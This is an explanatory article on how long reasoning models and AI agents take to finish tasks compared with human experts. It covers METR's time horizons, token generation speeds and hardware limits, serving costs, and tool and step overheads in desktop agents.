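# How long reasoning models and AI agents take on hard tasks, compared with human experts

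## What is timed when AI and experts do the same task

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write faster than any person can, but they don't necessarily finish hard work sooner than a human expert. Since late 2024, the strongest models have mostly written out long stretches of reasoning before answering. On practical jobs, such as repairing a program, they also take many small steps and wait for the result of each. So even if AI will think tens of times faster than people, as some claim, that speed alone doesn't determine how long the repair takes.

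A language model reads and writes text in tokens, pieces that are often shorter than a word. It writes them in order, each depending on the ones before it, so a long answer takes longer than a short one. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of intermediate reasoning before it answers. The user waits for the whole chain, even when it is hidden or the answer is a single number.

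An agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing each action after seeing the result of the last. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes a basic agent from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The model writes one command, a surrounding program runs it and returns the output, and the cycle repeats until the model submits its work or reaches a usage limit. The time the agent takes includes both the model's writing and the running of the commands.

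Computer engineers distinguish latency, the time from when a request or task is submitted until it is complete, from throughput, the total work a system finishes per unit of time. A company that serves a thousand users at once, each of whom waits ten minutes, has a latency of ten minutes and a throughput of 6,000 answers an hour. If it doubles its machines, it can serve twice as many users, but each may still wait ten minutes. A claim that a data centre does the work of a million people is about throughput, not how soon any one job will be ready.

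### One task, several speed ratios

For a single job, the basic quantity is wall-clock time: the time that passes between setting a task and receiving the finished result, whatever happens in between. For people there is also working time, the hours a person spends on the task, leaving out nights, breaks and other work. The speed ratio compares the two sides:

speed ratio = expert time ÷ AI time, for the same task at the same quality

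Above 1, the AI is faster. The formula is trivial, but people can fill it in very differently.

In an invented example, a company's billing program charges some customers the wrong tax. The instructions fit on one page, and the code comes with automatic tests. A skilled programmer who has never seen the program needs 120 minutes to find the fault, fix it and get the tests to pass. An agent submits its fix after an assumed 20 minutes, and a colleague needs 10 minutes to review either fix.

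| What counts | Expert | Agent | Speed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time to a first draft | 120 min | 20 min | 6 |
| Calendar time; the expert starts at 4 pm on Friday, leaves at 5 and finishes at 10 am on Monday | 66 hours | 20 min | 198 |
| Accepted result, both pass review the first time | 130 min | 30 min | 4.3 |
| Accepted result, half of the agent's runs fail and it starts again | 130 min | 60 min on average | 2.2 |
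| First draft, against an expert who knows the program and works 5 times faster | 24 min | 20 min | 1.2 |
| First draft, against an expert who knows the program and works 18 times faster | 7 min | 20 min | 0.3 |

For one short job, the weekend row is more or less a trick, but the effect is steadier over longer jobs. A week has 168 hours and a full-time employee works about 40 of them, so an AI system working nonstop at human pace would deliver 4.2 times sooner. Kwa and colleagues count the "one-month" tasks in their forecasts as 167 working hours, which a continuous worker at human pace would complete in seven days. This gain comes from working more hours per week rather than thinking faster, and a company can get part of it with night shifts or staff in other time zones. Working time is therefore better for judging whether the AI works faster, and calendar time for judging who delivers first.

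The faster an agent works, the larger the share of its completion time that goes to human review. In a side experiment, METR had people grade fixes to real issues in one of its own code repositories, on a scale from 0 (needs a fundamental rewrite) to 1 (ready to merge as it is). The repository's maintainers took 3.5 minutes per submission on average, and outside contractors took 8. Ten minutes of review would add a twelfth to the programmer's two hours, but half to the agent's 20 minutes. METR also notes on *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its web page of current measurements, that agents do substantially worse when grading is holistic instead of automatic. Stopping the clock when the tests pass will therefore, on some tasks, credit the agent with work that nobody would accept.

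The row with failed runs is based on the generous assumptions that the reviewer catches every failure and that each new run has the same 50% chance of success, so that two runs are enough on average. In practice, failures are concentrated in certain tasks. METR found that, on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent built on GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Further runs on the tasks it always fails only add minutes, so those tasks have no speed ratio and are left out of an average over successful runs.

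METR also leaves experts' failed attempts out of its timings. Of 558 human attempts at its longer tasks, 286 succeeded. Kwa and colleagues say they excluded the rest because some people lacked the expertise for the task, some apparently got bored or were interrupted, and the pay scheme made it worthwhile to guess quickly or give up and move on to an easier task. These reasons are fair, but leaving out the time spent on failed attempts makes the experts look faster than they were.

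Apart from the weekend, the choice of expert changes the ratio of expert time to agent time most. In the repository experiment, METR also timed the fixes themselves. On one issue a maintainer needed 5 minutes and a contractor 81, and both fixes were good enough to merge unchanged. On the issues both groups attempted, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. The evidence is thin, since it covers only four pairs from one repository and one of the contractors' fixes scored only 0.25, but we would expect people new to a codebase to be slower. If the same gap held for the billing program, the agent's sixfold lead would become a near tie or a clear loss. Either comparison can be right, depending on whether the company would otherwise use a freelancer or its own engineer who wrote the program.

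### METR's time horizon

The best-known comparisons of AI systems with expert times are METR's time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an AI system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. It does not measure how fast the AI system works. Kwa and colleagues built the first version from 170 tasks, nearly all in software. The shortest tasks, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, take a person a second or two, and the longest take many hours.

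For all but the shortest tasks, METR paid outside professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who had about five years of experience on average. They worked in the same computing environment as the agents, and METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating. They earned bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than the others. The time for a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts (the nth root of the product of their n times), which a single very slow attempt raises less than it would an ordinary average. One of the paper's main authors wrote in clarifications published in January that ordinary averages would be about 25% higher (METR, 2026).

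The resulting times include more than skilled work. METR staff watched 50 of the recordings and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit. An agent reads a page of instructions in seconds, so part of any speed advantage it has on short tasks comes from faster reading. Some of the times were also not measured. The researchers used estimates for 21 tasks. For a set of research engineering problems, they fixed the duration at eight hours, told people to score as high as they could, and used the average score as the pass mark.

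On the agents' side, METR ran each agent about eight times on each task and reduced every run to a pass or a fail. It then fitted a curve for each agent:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

Here p is the agent's chance of success, t is the human time for the task, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a probability. Each agent has its own fitted values of β, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h, the horizon. When t equals h, the bracket is zero, so p is σ(0), which is one half.

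Suppose an agent's horizon at 50% success is 120 minutes, the length of the billing task. In the paper's data, the horizon at 80% success was four to six times shorter. If it is five times shorter for this agent, the agent should succeed on 80% of tasks that take an expert 24 minutes and on half of those as long as the billing task. Because the curve is symmetrical, it should also succeed on 20% of tasks that take an expert ten hours.

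The formula does not include the agent's running time. METR limits tokens and time, but within those limits a pass after four minutes counts the same as a pass after four hours. An agent with a horizon of several hours may therefore have run for minutes or for days. People often miss this. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that MIT Technology Review described the chart as often misinterpreted and blamed the complexity of its measures. In its January clarifications, METR describes agents' horizon as "the amount of serial human labor they can replace with a 50% success rate". METR says it is not the length of time that agents can act on their own.

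Because that definition requires the work to be "serial", METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task. A thousand people could solve them at the same time. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes the next problem.

METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, mostly because they take fewer actions, but it gives no exact figures. It does not publish run times because they vary so much with the company that serves the model and with the agent's setup. Run times also can't be worked out from human times. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that AI systems can quickly do some tasks that would take people extremely long, while some simple spatial problems are easy for people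 and hard for AI. Even within METR's own suite, human time is an uneven guide to difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the curves on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains.

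The human times used to calculate speed ratios contain considerable error. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and counted failed human attempts as evidence that a task is longer than the successful attempts suggest, which raised the time horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between one person and another would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The rate at which horizons double shifted by less than 10% in every variant. An error that lengthens every task by the same proportion doesn't affect that rate, but it does change the speed ratio. If the billing task takes experts 50% longer than the recorded time, the agent's speed ratio is also 50% larger.

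The problem gets worse as tasks get longer. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and warned that the human times for long tasks are more often guesses. METR's latest revision, dated 20 November, adds tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra complete tasks that take an expert about a working week. That week is the expert's time, and the agent may have taken an afternoon. Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, so on the longest tasks the expert's time in the speed ratio is largely guesswork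 as well.

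## How reasoning tokens become minutes

When the agent in the billing example sends its model a request for the next command, the request travels to a data centre and waits until the chips have room for it. The model first reads the prompt, which contains the instructions, the code and a record of what the agent has done so far. This phase is called prefill. The model then writes its reply, including any hidden reasoning, in a phase called decode. Prefill is hundreds of times faster per token than decode.

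The whole prompt is available from the start, so chips can process thousands of its tokens at once. Epoch AI, a research organisation, measured how quickly several 2026 models returned their first token with reasoning switched off. By its fitted curves, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol took 1.3 seconds for a prompt of about 50,000 tokens and 17.4 seconds for one of about 850,000, roughly the length of seven novels. OpenAI's models slowed down disproportionately on very long prompts, probably because they compare every token with every earlier one, so doubling the prompt quadruples that work. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 showed no such effect. Every model tested would still process 850,000 tokens in under half a minute.

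Time spent in the queue is harder to measure from outside. On four models, Epoch AI found a delay of 0.5 to 1.8 seconds, including network time, that didn't depend on the prompt's length. Nearly identical requests also took different amounts of time, and Epoch AI suspects that queueing and routing caused much of the variation.

Writing can't go side by side in the same way, because each token depends on the ones before it. Every token takes its own forward pass, one run of the calculation through all the layers of the model. The time for a request is therefore:

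time = queue + prompt reading + tokens written ÷ tokens per second

If the agent writes 90,000 tokens on the billing task at 75 tokens per second, it takes 1,200 seconds, the 20 minutes assumed earlier. A few seconds of queueing and reading the input make little difference to a single long reply, but an agent incurs them at every step. It also waits for its tools, and the formula leaves out that time.

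In the expert's 120 minutes, or 7,200 seconds, the model can write 540,000 tokens. This is the break-even length, and if the model needs more tokens than that, the expert finishes first. It equals the expert's time multiplied by the model's writing speed, so it depends on both. For the programmer who knows the code and needs only 7 minutes, the break-even length falls to 31,500 tokens. The agent needs more than that, so the programmer finishes first.

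At three quarters of a word per token, 75 tokens per second is about 56 words per second. People read about four words per second, so the model writes about 14 times faster than a person reads. But its 90,000 tokens come to some 67,500 words, which would take a person 4.7 hours to read. The expert fixes the fault in two hours, so the expert must be using less inner speech than that. Because the model goes through more words to reach the answer, its 20 minutes is only 6 times faster than the expert's time.

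### Why memory limits the pace

A model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, set during training. For every token it writes, the chips must fetch the weights from memory, then multiply and add. They can do the arithmetic much faster than they can fetch the weights. Steinhardt (2022), in *How Fast Can We Perform a Forward Pass?*, worked through a small example with half a gigabyte of weights on a single A100, an Nvidia chip from 2020. Fetching the weights takes 330 millionths of a second and the arithmetic takes 1.6 millionths, so the chip's arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time.

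The time it takes to read a model's weights sets an upper limit on its speed. Suppose a model uses 100 GB of weights for each token and runs on eight chips that can each read 8 TB per second, or 64 TB per second together. Reading 100 GB takes 1.56 milliseconds, so the model can write at most 640 tokens per second, however fast the chips do arithmetic.

The chips also have to read the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for every earlier token so the system doesn't have to recompute them at each step. The cache grows with the length of the text. If it reaches 28 GB on a long job, the chips must read 128 GB in total for each token, and the limit drops to 500 tokens per second. Generation therefore slows as a chain of reasoning gets longer, unless the model's design keeps the cache small.

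The obvious remedy is to spread the weights over more chips, so that each has less to read. But the chips must then combine their partial results several times in every layer, and they wait for one another each time. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives a simplified formula for a single user on N chips:

$$\text{time per token} = n_{\text{layers}} \cdot 4 \cdot 2\,\mu\text{s} \cdot (\sqrt{N} - 1) + \frac{\text{bytes of weights}}{N \cdot \text{bandwidth per chip}}$$

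The first term is the waiting, with four exchanges per layer, and it grows with the number of chips. The second is the reading, which shrinks. For Llama 3 70B, a Meta model from 2024 with 80 layers and 140 GB of weights, on Nvidia's H100 chips, the formula gives the following:

| Chips | Reading weights | Waiting for other chips | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5.3 ms | 1.2 ms | 155 |
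| 26 | 1.6 ms | 2.6 ms | 235 |
| 100 | 0.4 ms | 5.8 ms | 162 |

The model generates text fastest on this hardware with 26 chips. By then, communication delays take longer than reading from memory, and using 100 chips would make each answer slower. Memory therefore limits speed in small installations, while Erdil concludes that communication delay is the tighter constraint in large ones. The formula is crude because it ignores long contexts and the volume of data that the chips exchange, but the fastest provider using Nvidia chips was then serving this model at about 150 tokens per second, within a factor of two of the predicted maximum.

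Larger models are also slower. Under some further assumptions about how designers scale their models, the time per token grows with the square root of the number of weights, so a model with ten times the weights should write at a little under a third of the speed. Erdil checks this against Google's PaLM models, which took at best 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token at 8, 62 and 540 billion weights.

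Earlier estimates were much more optimistic. Steinhardt calculated that a cluster of A100s could run a forward pass of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, in about 0.7 milliseconds, compared with 250 milliseconds for a person to read a word. At that speed, Chinchilla would write more than 1,400 tokens per second. Steinhardt also estimated that running the chips at half their capacity would make each pass four times as fast, and running them at a third would make it nine times as fast, until other delays became the limit.

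Steinhardt assumed that the links between distant chips would never be the bottleneck, and noted that a pass would take longer if they were. In practice, the links did become the bottleneck. Erdil set out partly to explain why companies served models much more slowly than predicted, and the main reason is the growing wait between chips. For a model of Chinchilla's size, the maximum speed in the table is a sixth of what Steinhardt expected, even on a newer chip. Our invented agent, at 75 tokens per second, is 19 times slower than the 2022 figure.

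A processor's clock speed is almost useless for predicting how fast a model generates tokens, though some people use it to compare chips with brains because a processor ticks billions of times a second and a neuron fires at most a few hundred times. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* points out that one matrix multiplication, the basic operation in a model, takes at least 100 millionths of a second if it is to make good use of the chip. A typical model runs two or more of them in sequence in each of about 100 layers, which adds up to 20 thousandths of a second per token, or 50 tokens per second.

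### Many users on the same chips

Leaving a chip idle 99% of the time wastes money, so operators process many requests together, which is called batching. The chip fetches a weight and uses it for every request in the batch before fetching the next. In Steinhardt's small example, increasing the batch from one request to 256 raises the time for a pass from 330 to 400 millionths of a second, so each user waits about a fifth longer while the chip does 256 times as much work per pass.

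Adding users to a batch barely slows generation until the arithmetic takes as long as fetching the model's weights. Finn estimates in *How fast can an LLM go?* that this happens at about 295 tokens per pass on one recent chip. If nothing else changed with batch size, operators would fill each machine to that point and wouldn't have to choose between speed and cost.

But users share only the weights. Each has a separate stored context, which the chips must read as well. In the invented model above, with 100 GB of weights, 28 GB of context per user and 64 TB per second of bandwidth, reading alone sets these limits:

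| Users at once | Read per pass | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, all users | Time for 90,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 GB | 500 | 500 | 3 min |
| 8 | 324 GB | 198 | 1,580 | 7.6 min |
| 32 | 996 GB | 64 | 2,056 | 23 min |

The same eight chips can run either one copy of the agent that finishes the billing task in 3 minutes or 32 copies that each take 23 minutes. The second arrangement does about four times as much work in the same time. Citing the 3-minute speed together with the 32 copies overstates what the chips can do, because they can't achieve both at once.

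Larger batches also add time in two other ways. First, the chips exchange more data, which Erdil finds is the main reason that fast serving needs small batches. Second, the chips read more of the weights if the model is a mixture of experts, as many recent models are, because each token uses only some of the weights and different tokens use different ones. If each token uses one sixteenth of the expert weights, chosen at random, one user's request reads a sixteenth of them per pass, but 32 users' requests together read about 87%. A busy machine running a model with 100 GB of active weights per token can therefore read several times that much per pass.

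Erdil searched over numbers of chips and batch sizes to find the lowest cost at each speed for each model. For Llama 3.1 405B on H100s rented at $2 an hour, a sensible compromise is eight chips serving 58 users at 61 tokens per second each, for $1.31 per million tokens. The maximum speed is 122 tokens per second, which takes 48 chips serving a single user and costs about $220 per million tokens at the same rent. This last doubling of speed multiplies the cost by more than 160. At lower speeds, cost rises much more slowly with speed.

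Measurements agree at least in direction. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) cites a test by Zhuang and colleagues in which serving 48 requests at once instead of 8 cut the cost per token by a factor of 2.6. If the hardware stayed the same, total output rose 2.6-fold while the number of simultaneous requests rose sixfold, so each user received tokens at a little under half the original speed.

### Ways to write faster

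The most widely used trick, speculative decoding, takes advantage of the fact that models read faster than they write. A small, fast model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass, as it would read a prompt. The large model keeps the guesses before the first one it rejects and replaces that one. The small model then guesses again. The rule for accepting guesses ensures that the final text has the same probabilities as if the large model had written every token itself, so there is no loss of quality.

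How much time this saves depends on how often the guesses are right. If the large model accepts each guess with probability α and the small model makes γ guesses per round, one round yields on average

$$\frac{1 - \alpha^{\gamma}}{1 - \alpha}$$

tokens. Erdil estimates acceptance rates of 0.7 to 0.9 for pairs of Llama models. With α at 0.8 and five guesses, a round yields 3.4 tokens. If the large model takes 10 thousandths of a second per pass and the small one takes 1, the round lasts 15, which makes 4.5 per token and a speed-up of 2.2. Longer guesses soon stop helping, because at that acceptance rate a round can never yield more than five tokens on average. Erdil's full model, which also counts costs, finds a gain of 66% for Llama 3 70B and a doubling for the 405B version at the same price per token. Serious providers probably all do something like this already, so it mostly explains today's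 speeds and promises little on top of them.

Operators can also shrink the weights by storing each number in 8 bits instead of 16. This halves the amount of weight data the chips must read but doesn't shorten the time they spend waiting for each other, so in Erdil's simple formula it raises the top speed by only about a quarter. Erdil also finds that across three generations of Nvidia hardware, from the V100 to the H100, the speed available at a fixed cost per token rose by around 25% with each new generation.

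A more radical change is to keep the weights in SRAM, a much faster kind of memory on the chip itself, as Groq does with the chips it builds. But each chip holds very little. If a chip had half a gigabyte of SRAM, 100 GB of weights would need 200 chips before storing any user's context. Erdil notes that the weights then have to be spread along a chain of chips, each of which handles some of the layers and passes the result on. The operator needs a large installation and enough users to keep it busy.

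Diffusion language models start from a block of blanks or random tokens and fill in or correct many of them in each pass, rather than writing one token at a time, so they may need far fewer passes than there are tokens. One of them, Inception's Mercury 2.5, wrote 1,178 tokens per second in early November 2026, according to the *LLM Leaderboard* of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. At that speed it would write the agent's 90,000 tokens in 76 seconds, if it could do the task. Artificial Analysis listed no score on its Intelligence Index, a combined measure from nine difficult tests, for Mercury or for Celeris-1, the fastest model on the leaderboard at 1,581 tokens per second. At such speeds the other terms of the formula begin to matter. Mercury took about 4 seconds to give a short test answer, and 3.6 of those seconds passed before the first token arrived.

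Customers can pay for faster answers from a top model. Anthropic offers the same Claude models at up to 2.5 times the speed, with no change in quality, according to its *Fast mode* documentation. The company describes fast mode only as a configuration that puts speed before cost efficiency, which sounds like a move along Erdil's curve towards smaller batches. When fast mode came out for Claude Opus 4.6, it cost $150 per million tokens written, six times the standard $25, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*. For Opus 4.8, a later model, Anthropic charged $50 for fast mode. For Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model in late 2026, the fast price is $80, twice the standard $40 listed in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* announcement.

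So the premium has fallen from sixfold to twofold. If Fable 5.2 wrote the billing agent's 90,000 tokens, they would cost $3.60 at the standard rate and $7.20 in fast mode. At the full 2.5 times standard speed, writing them would take 8 minutes instead of 20, and the break-even length would rise from 540,000 tokens to 1.35 million. Saving 12 minutes for an extra $3.60 is cheap if a programmer is waiting. Anthropic recommends fast mode for that sort of work and standard speed for long autonomous tasks, so agents may in practice run well below the speeds their developers could sell. Prices include the developer's margin, so they are only a rough guide to the cost of providing the extra speed.

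### Speeds in late 2026

The strongest models generate tens of tokens per second. The early November table from Artificial Analysis lists 67 tokens per second for GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort setting, 89 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 94 for Claude Opus 5.5 and only 30 for the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro. Smaller models from the same developers can be much faster, such as Claude Haiku 5.5 at 235. The 75 tokens per second in the billing example is therefore typical of a top model.

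These speeds depend on how tokens per second is defined. Artificial Analysis' older *LLM Performance Leaderboard* measures it only after the first token arrives. By mid-November, the company was dividing tokens by the whole request time, including the wait for the first token, according to its *Comparison of Models*. The later method gives GPT-6 Astra 45 tokens per second at the same setting, down from 67, though much of the drop may be due to the new definition.

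Speed in tokens explains surprisingly little about who finishes first, because models differ so much in how many tokens they write. The clearest case is a single model at different settings. GPT-6 Astra lets the user choose how much effort it puts into reasoning, and Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* page gives these results on the Intelligence Index:

| Effort | Score | Tokens per second | Minutes per task | Seconds to first token of the answer |
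|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 49 | 3.1 | 3 |
| Medium | 52 | 46 | 6.6 | 6 |
| High | 55 | 48 | 8.0 | 37 |
| Extra high | 55 | 47 | 9.4 | 97 |
| Maximum | 57 | 45 | 19.2 | 200 |

The writing speed hardly changes, but the time per task grows sixfold, doubling for the last two points of score. The final column comes from separate test requests and directly shows the delay caused by the hidden chain of thought. At maximum effort, the user waits more than three minutes before the answer starts.

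Artificial Analysis calculates the minutes per task by dividing the number of tokens a model writes by its speed. The result is the last term of the formula, and it is useful here because it leaves out the time that tools take to run. In its late-November figures, Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort had the top score of 65 and took 41 minutes per task, while GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62 and took 14 minutes. More time doesn't reliably mean better work when comparing different models. Solar Pro 4, from the Korean company Upstage, took 63 minutes per task and scored 14.

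Developers can therefore save time without changing the hardware, by training models to reason more briefly. In *LLMs can be faster*, Gwern (2025) argues that the chains are very wasteful and that developers could shorten them a lot by pruning needless branches, using terser wording, or replacing written reasoning with internal representations that never become text. Differences between existing models suggest that some could reason much more briefly. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had the same score at maximum effort, but Astra wrote 27,000 tokens per task and Fable 78,000. They write at almost the same speed. Fable produces 69 tokens per second at that setting, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* page, and Astra was measured at 67 in early November. If the billing agent needed nearly three times its 90,000 tokens, as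 Fable did relative to Astra, it would take 58 minutes instead of 20, and would be about twice as fast as the expert instead of six times as fast.

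## How waiting, extra steps and errors slow agents

So far, the billing agent's 20 minutes have covered only the time its model spends writing. The agent also has to open files, change code and run tests, and some agents need a person's permission before doing anything risky. For an agent that takes n steps, the completion time is therefore a sum:

$$T = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (m_i + u_i + w_i)$$

Here m is the model's time at step i, including queueing and reading, u is the tool's time, and w is the wait for permission. *Multi-Objective Scheduling of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Workflows in Cloud Computing* (2026) simulates agents with m and u, and calculates tool time by multiplying each tool's delay by the number of calls.

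Suppose the billing agent takes 40 steps, and each needs 30 seconds from the model and 15 from the tools. That makes 20 minutes of reasoning and 10 of tools, so the agent's lead over the expert's 120 minutes falls from sixfold to fourfold. If four of the commands also need approval, and a colleague takes 5 minutes to answer each request, the job takes 50 minutes. A faster model shortens only the first term:

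| Model speed | Time without approvals | Speed ratio | Time with approvals | Speed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 30 min | 4 | 50 min | 2.4 |
| 2.5 times faster | 18 min | 6.7 | 38 min | 3.2 |
| 10 times faster | 12 min | 10 | 32 min | 3.8 |
| Instant | 10 min | 12 | 30 min | 4 |

### Waiting for tools

In most measurements, running the model takes up more than half of an agent's time. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) puts the model's share at 71 to 98% across several benchmarks. *SPORK* (2026) found that tools took 16% of the time on simulated customer-service databases, 19% on questions that need a web search, and 37% on questions that need extensive browsing. The invented agent therefore spends a relatively high share of its time on tools, at one third.

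Coding agents can spend more than half their time on things other than running the model. In *AgentCgroup* (2026), agents worked on software tasks for 5 to 11 minutes each. The model took 40 to 45% of that time, tools took 13 to 24%, and starting up the agent and its isolated test machine took the rest. Even if the model had answered instantly, the agents would have finished at most 1.8 times as fast. Tests took most of the time spent running commands for an agent built on Claude Haiku, and nearly half for one built on the Chinese model GLM.

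A few very long calls account for most of the time agents spend waiting for tools. In *TraceLab* (2026), coding agents' tool calls averaged 16.8 seconds. For Claude, the 4.9% of calls that lasted over a minute made up 92% of tool time, while the 70% that finished within a second made up less than 1%. In the browsing test, the median wait for a web page was 1.19 seconds, but one call in twenty took 70 seconds or more.

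A program that takes 20 minutes to compile takes that long whether an expert or an agent starts it. Experiments can take much longer. Suppose a research project needs five three-hour training runs, each designed from the results of the last, plus ten hours of thought by an expert or one hour by an agent. The expert needs 25 hours and the agent 16, a speed ratio of 1.6, although the agent thinks ten times faster. Waiting for a supplier who answers email once a day reduces the agent's advantage in the same way.

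Some waits are built into the test software, and removing them doesn't necessarily make agents faster. OSWorld is a benchmark of 369 desktop tasks, such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a browser setting. Its standard software pauses for two seconds after every action to let the screen update. In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) built a version that returns a screenshot within 30 milliseconds. On 50 of the tasks, this cut the time GPT-6 Astra spent waiting for the machine from 12.7 seconds per task to 0.3, but the average time per task rose from 90 seconds to 99.

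The screenshots now arrived before the programs had redrawn their windows. In one run, the agent opened a "Save As" dialog, got a screenshot that didn't show it and asked for another, which arrived 5.8 seconds later. A pause of a tenth of a second would have been enough, but current models haven't learned to choose such short pauses. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026) also points out that OSWorld's long waits hide timing failures like this.

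### Longer histories slow later steps

An agent's prompt grows with every step. If each of the billing agent's 40 steps adds 2,500 tokens, the last prompt is 100,000 tokens. A system that reprocesses the whole prompt at each step processes 2,500 × (1 + 2 + … + 40) tokens, or 2.05 million. If it keeps its earlier results in the key-value cache, it processes only the new tokens at each step, 100,000 in total.

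*OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) found that agents' late steps took up to three times as long as early ones. The agents sent every earlier screenshot and plan with each request, and reading them caused most of the delay in planning. A year later, *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* found that models spent far more time writing than reading, presumably because caching had become routine.

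Even with caching, a model writes more slowly as the stored history grows. Caching also works only while the beginning of the prompt stays the same. If an agent keeps its prompt short by deleting its oldest step each time it adds a new one, the system has to reread the rest. In *Realtime-Bench*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead delete old history in large blocks, so the cache stays valid for many steps between deletions.

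### Where desktop agents lost time in 2025

Abhyankar and colleagues timed two leading open-source agents, Agent S2 and GTA1, on 39 OSWorld tasks. At each step, S2 uses a large model to plan the next action, a small model to find the right spot on the screen, and the large model again to reflect on whether the action worked. Planning took 53% of S2's time and reflection took 34%. GTA1 drafts several plans at once and uses a model to judge them, but it has no reflection stage. It spent 75% of its time on planning and 23% on judging. Taking screenshots and performing the actions took about 3% of S2's time and 1% of GTA1's.

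The agents were very slow by current standards. S2 needed 50 steps and over 40 minutes to create a user account with access to a single folder, and GTA1 took nearly twice as long. In another case, an agent took 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs. Abhyankar and colleagues estimate that a person with basic computer skills would need less than 30 seconds, so the agent's speed ratio was at most about 0.04.

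To see how many steps were unnecessary, two computer science graduate students wrote out the shortest sequence of actions they could find for each of the 369 tasks. They followed the online instructions that came with most tasks and worked out the rest themselves. Each checked the other's work, and they confirmed every sequence by performing it on the test machine. They also grouped actions that need only one look at the screen, such as clicking on a field, typing and pressing Enter. In the spreadsheet program, this reduced the average sequence from 13.2 actions to 4.5 groups.

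The paper's best-known result is that even the best agents take 2.7 to 4.3 times more steps than necessary. That isn't actually a count of steps. It comes from an efficiency score with two factors:

$$\text{score} = \left(\text{average of } \text{success} \times \frac{\text{human steps}}{\text{agent steps}}\right) \times \left(1 - \frac{\text{average steps in failed runs}}{\text{step limit}}\right)$$

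Each task counts as 1 if the agent succeeds and 0 if it fails. The best agent succeeded on 41.4% of tasks and scored 15.6% against the students' single-action sequences and 9.6% against the grouped ones. Its success rate was therefore 2.7 and 4.3 times these scores. But the score also penalises long failures, so it can be low even when the successful runs are efficient. If failed runs used half the step limit on average, the successful ones needed only about a third more steps than the single-action sequences.

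The number of steps is also a poor measure of how long a task takes, and people, like agents, have to wait for slow programs. In *OS-Omni* (2026), people averaged 46 steps and 207 seconds per Android task, but 89 steps and 165 seconds per Mac task.

In GTA1's runs, the planner often chose the right action, but the model that located things on the screen repeatedly clicked in the wrong place. These loops used up 66% of the steps in failed tasks of more than 50 steps. When asked to make Bing the default search engine, the agent wasted 72 of its 100 steps this way, and one of the loops lasted 27 minutes.

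### Desktop agents in 2026

By September 2026, the best agents had roughly caught up with people on OSWorld. These are some of the results from Aggarwal and colleagues, who used a representative subset of 50 tasks. A round is one batch of actions sent to the computer:

| Agent and reasoning effort | Score | Rounds | Tokens written | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, low | 90.8% | 5.9 | 1,579 | 90 s |
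| Claude Opus 5, low | 87.6% | 14.0 | 1,795 | 86 s |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 91.6% | 16.6 | 1,564 | 127 s |
| Kimi K3, maximum | 89.6% | 11.7 | 10,435 | 444 s |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, low | 33.6% | 39.5 | 1,598 | 492 s |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, medium | 57.6% | 28.3 | 4,125 | 268 s |

In the original OSWorld study, people succeeded on 72% of the tasks and took a median of 112 seconds, so GPT-6 Astra's speed ratio is about 1.25. The comparison is rough because the human figure is a median over all 369 tasks and the model's is an average over 50, but both times are far below 40 minutes.

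At medium reasoning effort, Gemini 3 Flash Preview wrote more than twice as many tokens as at low effort but finished in little more than half the time. At low effort, it kept trying things that didn't work, such as entering text into a spreadsheet with key combinations. But Gemini 3.8 Flash took twice as long at medium effort as at low effort, and its score didn't change.

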